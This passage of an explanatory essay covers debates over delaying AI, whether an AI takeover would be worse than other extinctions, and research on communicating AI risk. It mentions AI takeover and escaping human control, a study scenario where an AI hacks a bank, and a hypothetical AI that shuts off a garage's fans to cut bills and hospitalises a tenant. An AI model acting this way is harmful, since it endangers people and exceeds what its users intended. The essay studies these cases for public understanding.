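Supporters of delay can also reply that failing to rescue someone is different from putting them in danger. A company that risks a patient's life without asking might wrong the patient, while one that hasn't yet invented a cure does not. This reply is weaker when a government forbids research, because the government is then preventing a rescue. A better reply may be that a government could slow the most powerful general systems and leave narrower medical tools alone, although more people would die if the best cures need the most powerful systems.

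### If AI replaced humanity

A third position questions how bad extinction by AI would be compared with extinction from other causes. Many arguments for delay rely on the size of the future. If humanity could last for millions of years, postponing progress by a decade loses very little, while extinction loses nearly everything, so even a tiny reduction in the risk seems worth a long wait. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, reply that this argument holds for an asteroid, which might leave the Earth empty, but not for AI. An AI system that took over could build its own civilisation, whose members might also live good lives.

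On this view, treating the two extinctions as equal means valuing the human species for its own sake. People who hold it still think that killing everyone alive would be a disaster, but they would weigh those deaths against the lives lost to delay, without adding billions of future lives to one side.

One reply is that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain no wellbeing. Even a small chance of this could matter enormously. Schubert and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and a 1% chance that it would be worthless. The expected loss is then 1% of 10¹⁶, or 100 trillion lives, about 12,500 times the number of people alive today.

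Defenders of the third position answer that an AI civilisation might equally be better than ours, so the possible gains could cancel the possible losses. But killing 8 billion people would be evidence about a system's values, and it's hard to see why anyone should expect such a system to be as kind as the civilisation it destroyed. Someone can also prefer a future with friendship and humour without caring which species enjoys them. That person would object to some AI successors and welcome others, so the preference isn't simply a bias towards humans.

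The argument also responds to a premise that most people don't seem to hold. When Schubert and colleagues asked participants without further prompting, most did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that some people survive. If they object to extinction mainly because of the deaths, learning that an AI civilisation would follow would not comfort them. A takeover would also kill people who had never agreed to the risk, however happy their successors were.

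People do care about the long-term future when they hear that it will be wonderful. In another version of the British experiment, participants read that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 77%. But that future was a human one, and participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. An AI civilisation might preserve both, so their answers don't show how much they would value a happy future without people.

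## Telling people about AI risk

Officials, companies and campaigners who explain AI risks to the public have to decide what to compare those risks with, which words to use and whom to name. Researchers have tested many of these choices, and the results contradict some long-standing advice.

### "Safer than smoking"

Suppose a robotaxi company tells a public meeting that its cars are less dangerous to pedestrians than smoking is to smokers. Specialists in risk communication have long discouraged such comparisons, even accurate ones. The classic warning is in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), a manual for chemical plant managers. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks by how well a plant's neighbours are likely to receive them.

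The top rank includes comparisons of a risk at two times, or of a risk with an official standard. For example, a manager might say that emissions have fallen by 40% since the plant installed new filters. Comparisons of unrelated risks are in the bottom rank. In the manual's example, a manager tells people at a meeting that a chemical in their air is less dangerous than driving there or smoking during the break.

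Listeners may wrongly conclude from this that a smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that people who drive or smoke have lost their right to object. Smokers chose to smoke, whereas the plant's neighbours did not choose to be exposed to the chemical. According to the manual, a comparison with peanut butter, which can contain traces of a natural poison, is at least as bad. Parents don't think of peanut butter as dangerous, so they are likely to find the manager patronising.

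Covello and his co-authors based their ranking on experience. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* by asking four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's example statements. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the ranking.

Critics thought this might be because the participants had imagined a calm, friendly town. To test this, Johnson (2003) gave over 200 New Jersey residents both the original scenario and one in which the town and the factory were in conflict (*Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*). The ranking failed in both scenarios, and also among people who said the scenario made them angry or that they lived near industry. Individuals disagreed so much that no single ranking could have suited them all.

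The manual's unrelated comparison was also unusually modest, since the imaginary manager claimed only to be putting the risk in context. In *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004), some of the 303 participants read an added sentence, "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." Those who read it did not rate the comparisons any worse. But the comparisons did not significantly reduce people's estimates of the factory's risk, so the manager would have gained little by using them.

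Comparisons can have a larger effect in a dispute, though the effect may not last. In *What Should We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Slovic, Kraus and Covello asked 117 people to act as jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All of them learned that three years at the school would cause 0.23 deaths per million pupils. Some also saw a table comparing this with 11 deaths per million from eating peanut butter and 88,000 from smoking. Others saw the table and then read a rebuttal by the school's expert witness.

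| Information given to jurors | Average perceived risk (1–7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos risk only | 3.53 | 54% |
| Asbestos risk and comparison table | 2.48 | 30% |
| Asbestos risk, comparison table and rebuttal | 3.53 | 52% |

The rebuttal included three arguments: most of the risks in the table were voluntary, while the children could not avoid the school; the average asbestos level could hide higher peaks; and the risk brought no benefit. The experiment can't show which argument persuaded people, so it is only partial evidence that consent matters.

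Johnson (2002) repeated the trial in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, and both the table and the rebuttal had much weaker effects. General beliefs, such as how likely a carcinogen is to cause cancer, mattered more. The rebuttal also seemed to lose its effect if the company's witness had already answered the criticisms.

Sandman later accepted that research had not confirmed all of the manual's conclusions, but maintained that its advice about the worst comparisons "holds firm", especially when people are outraged. Johnson's experiments give that view little support, although people who read about an angry town may not react as its residents would. The best reason to avoid "safer than smoking" may be that it is a bad argument, as an opponent can easily point out.

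The two figures may also differ in reliability. The manual's *Appendix B Tables List* warns that tables of risks often mix counted deaths with uncertain estimates. A claim that people are more likely to die in a car than in an AI catastrophe has this fault, because the car figure comes from accident records and the AI figure is an opinion.

### Human-like language and who did what

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that phrases such as "AI said" became much more common in the news after ChatGPT appeared. Critics worry that such language makes AI systems seem more independent than they are and hides the people who design and use them.

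*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Americans recruited online. The analysis covered 815 people who had passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Some read a version with human-like language, and others read much the same content without it. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

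Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or operator, and the AI system by how responsible each was for various harms. They also rated statements about losing control of AI, such as the claim that people might become unable to turn off advanced systems.

The human-like language made no clear difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another and so can provide evidence for no effect. Combined across both technologies, the data favoured little or no effect on responsibility or on fear of losing control. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, where the data favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility but were inconclusive about the user's and the AI's responsibility and about fear of losing control.

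Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on the responsibility of users and developers hardly changed. Even these articles did not clearly make people more worried about losing control. The questions about safety testing were different before and after reading, which may explain part of that change. But the question about society was the same both times, which suggests that a text's content can change opinions in one sitting even if human-like wording doesn't. The experiment did not test the effect of reading human-like wording for years.

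Wording may matter more when it changes who seems to have caused an accident. In *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010), 236 students read about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a restaurant fire. In one version she "had ignited the napkin", and in the other "the napkin had ignited". Students who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689 in the second group. However, a Croatian follow-up by Posavec, *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, found that wording affected blame for only some accidents, and found no effect on punishment.

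News about road crashes shows a similar effect. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues gave 999 people one of three reports of a crash involving a pedestrian. Focusing on the driver increased blame for the driver and reduced blame for the pedestrian. Pedal Love's *From Victim Blaming to Solutions Media Tip Sheet* (2023) puts the reduction at 30%. A report that put the crash in the context of other crashes increased support for safer roads. Reporters could also put AI accidents in context by mentioning similar failures and the rules that applied to the system.

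### Warnings of extinction

Some critics think extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines and short summaries about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

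The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still thought were more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. But the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, found no such drop.

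These findings concern what readers think shortly after seeing a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the findings don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose which danger to address, even if voters worry about all of them.

A separate concern for campaigners is whether extinction warnings lead anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, who saw four messages at a time and picked those most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

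Extinction messages could still have an effect even though they came last in a forced choice, and people may be bad at predicting what they will do. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the most popular theme, might therefore produce less campaigning than the survey suggests.

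A longer discussion can change the minds of people who choose to attend one. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The people surveyed were already far more worried than the public, and the survey had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how a random voter would react.

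### A power cut in San Francisco

Good safety statistics may not make people trust a machine. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut electricity to roughly 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across a third of the city. According to Slotkin, Waymo's driverless taxis treated the dead lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before going on. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, so some cars stopped and waited, several of them at the same junctions.

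Videos of the stalled cars spread on social media, local news covered them, and a member of the city's governing board called for a hearing. Yet none of the cars had crashed and nobody was hurt. Waymo later reported that its taxis had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night. Slotkin contrasts the attention the stalled cars received with the lack of news about the people who die in ordinary crashes every day, and concludes that being safe differs from feeling safe.

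But the public's reaction was more reasonable than this contrast suggests, because a low crash rate doesn't show whether a fleet will block the streets when ambulances and fire engines need to get through. The stalled cars were useful evidence about that, and they showed that many cars could fail at once for the same reason. The 7,000 successful crossings are hard to interpret without knowing how many cars stopped and for how long.

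Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, argue more generally that statistics often fail to persuade because the public judges a risk by more than its expected deaths and may also distrust the organisation that supplies the figures. More science can't settle a dispute of this kind, so they recommend giving the public a part in the decision. For example, they favour a process for siting waste facilities in which any community can refuse to host one.

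In a handout, Sandman (2004) recommends comparing risks in more than one way, including ways that make one's own side look worse. A robotaxi company could say that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do but are more likely to block a junction when the lights fail. This would at least answer the question people were asking after the power cut. It is uncertain whether such a comparison would increase trust, and the failure of the 1988 ranking is a good reason to test it first.

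### One accident, three statements

Suppose a landlord tells the AI system that runs his building to cut energy bills. The system switches off the garage fans, and carbon monoxide from the cars puts a tenant in hospital. The company that makes the system, here called Norvent, had let it control the fans. Someone could truthfully describe the accident in any of these ways:

- **Naming the machine:** An AI system switched off a building's fans, and a tenant ended up in hospital.
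- **Naming the user:** A landlord used AI to cut his energy bills, and a tenant ended up in hospital.
- **Naming the company:** Norvent sold an AI system that could switch off safety fans, and a tenant ended up in hospital.

The statement about the machine leaves out the landlord's request and Norvent's decision to let the system control the fans. Readers will probably blame the system most, because it seems to have chosen the harmful act, as the AI did when it hacked the bank in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. The statement names no person or company for readers who don't think a machine can deserve blame.

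If the statement names the landlord, readers don't learn that he never mentioned the fans. Some may assume he ordered the system to switch them off, and blame him as heavily as participants blamed the user who ordered the bank hack. The driver-focused crash reports also suggest this.

The last statement will probably lead readers to blame Norvent, as participants blamed the careless developer in the bank story. But it omits the landlord's request and the system's choice. It also suggests that Norvent was careless, which may be unfair if Norvent could not have foreseen the failure.

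These predictions rely on experiments about restaurant fires, road crashes and bank hacking, so a direct test might find smaller effects. None of the three statements mentions that the tenant had no say, which may be her strongest complaint.

### Honesty and what a fair statement contains

Campaigners for limits on AI benefit from describing harm as something the AI did, because people see AI as slightly more harmful when it seems autonomous. The benefit may be smaller than they expect, since experiments with the office assistant Corion found no clear increase in support for bans. Companies benefit from emphasizing the user's choice, as OpenAI did when it attributed a death partly to misuse. But a company can also benefit from saying that the AI made a decision, because this makes it sound as if no manager did.

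A campaign can also mislead people about its aims. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that stories about a teenager's suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They still recommend vivid stories of present harms, hoping that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules on AI risks more broadly. Such stories may be true, and parents have good reason to care about them. But a campaigner who mainly fears extinction and talks only about children conceals their reason for campaigning. Supporters may then be satisfied with age checks on chatbots, which would do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

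No wording is completely neutral. Kunreuther and Slovic describe an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read, for instance, that 68% of surgery patients survive the first year, and others that 32% die. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths, although the facts were identical. Since a writer can't avoid influencing readers, the best safeguard is to include the facts each side would prefer to leave out.

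A fair statement about an AI accident should therefore say who made the decisions, who was exposed to the danger and who could have refused it. It should also give a rate for comparison and admit what is uncertain. For the accident in the garage, with invented figures, it might read:

A tenant is in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning after a Norvent AI system switched off the garage fans in her building. Her landlord had told the system to cut energy bills but had not mentioned the fans. Norvent had let the system control them. Nobody had told the tenants about the system, and they could not opt out. Norvent says its system has run 40,000 buildings for three years, with two poisonings. Similar buildings without the system have about one poisoning a year per 50,000. Two cases are too few to show whether the system is safer, and nobody has checked Norvent's count.

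The usual rate would give 40,000 × 3 ÷ 50,000 = 2.4 poisonings, which is close to two. This compares the same danger in similar buildings, so it doesn't imply that tenants who smoke have no right to complain. There is no such record for an AI catastrophe, so a fair warning would give a range of expert estimates, say that they are opinions and name the experts.

This statement is much longer than the others, so a headline has room for only part of it, and some readers may stop before the part about the tenants. Researchers could compare the four statements by giving each to a separate group, asking readers to assign blame, and then asking them again after showing everyone a full account of the accident. The fairest statement would be the one whose readers changed their minds least.
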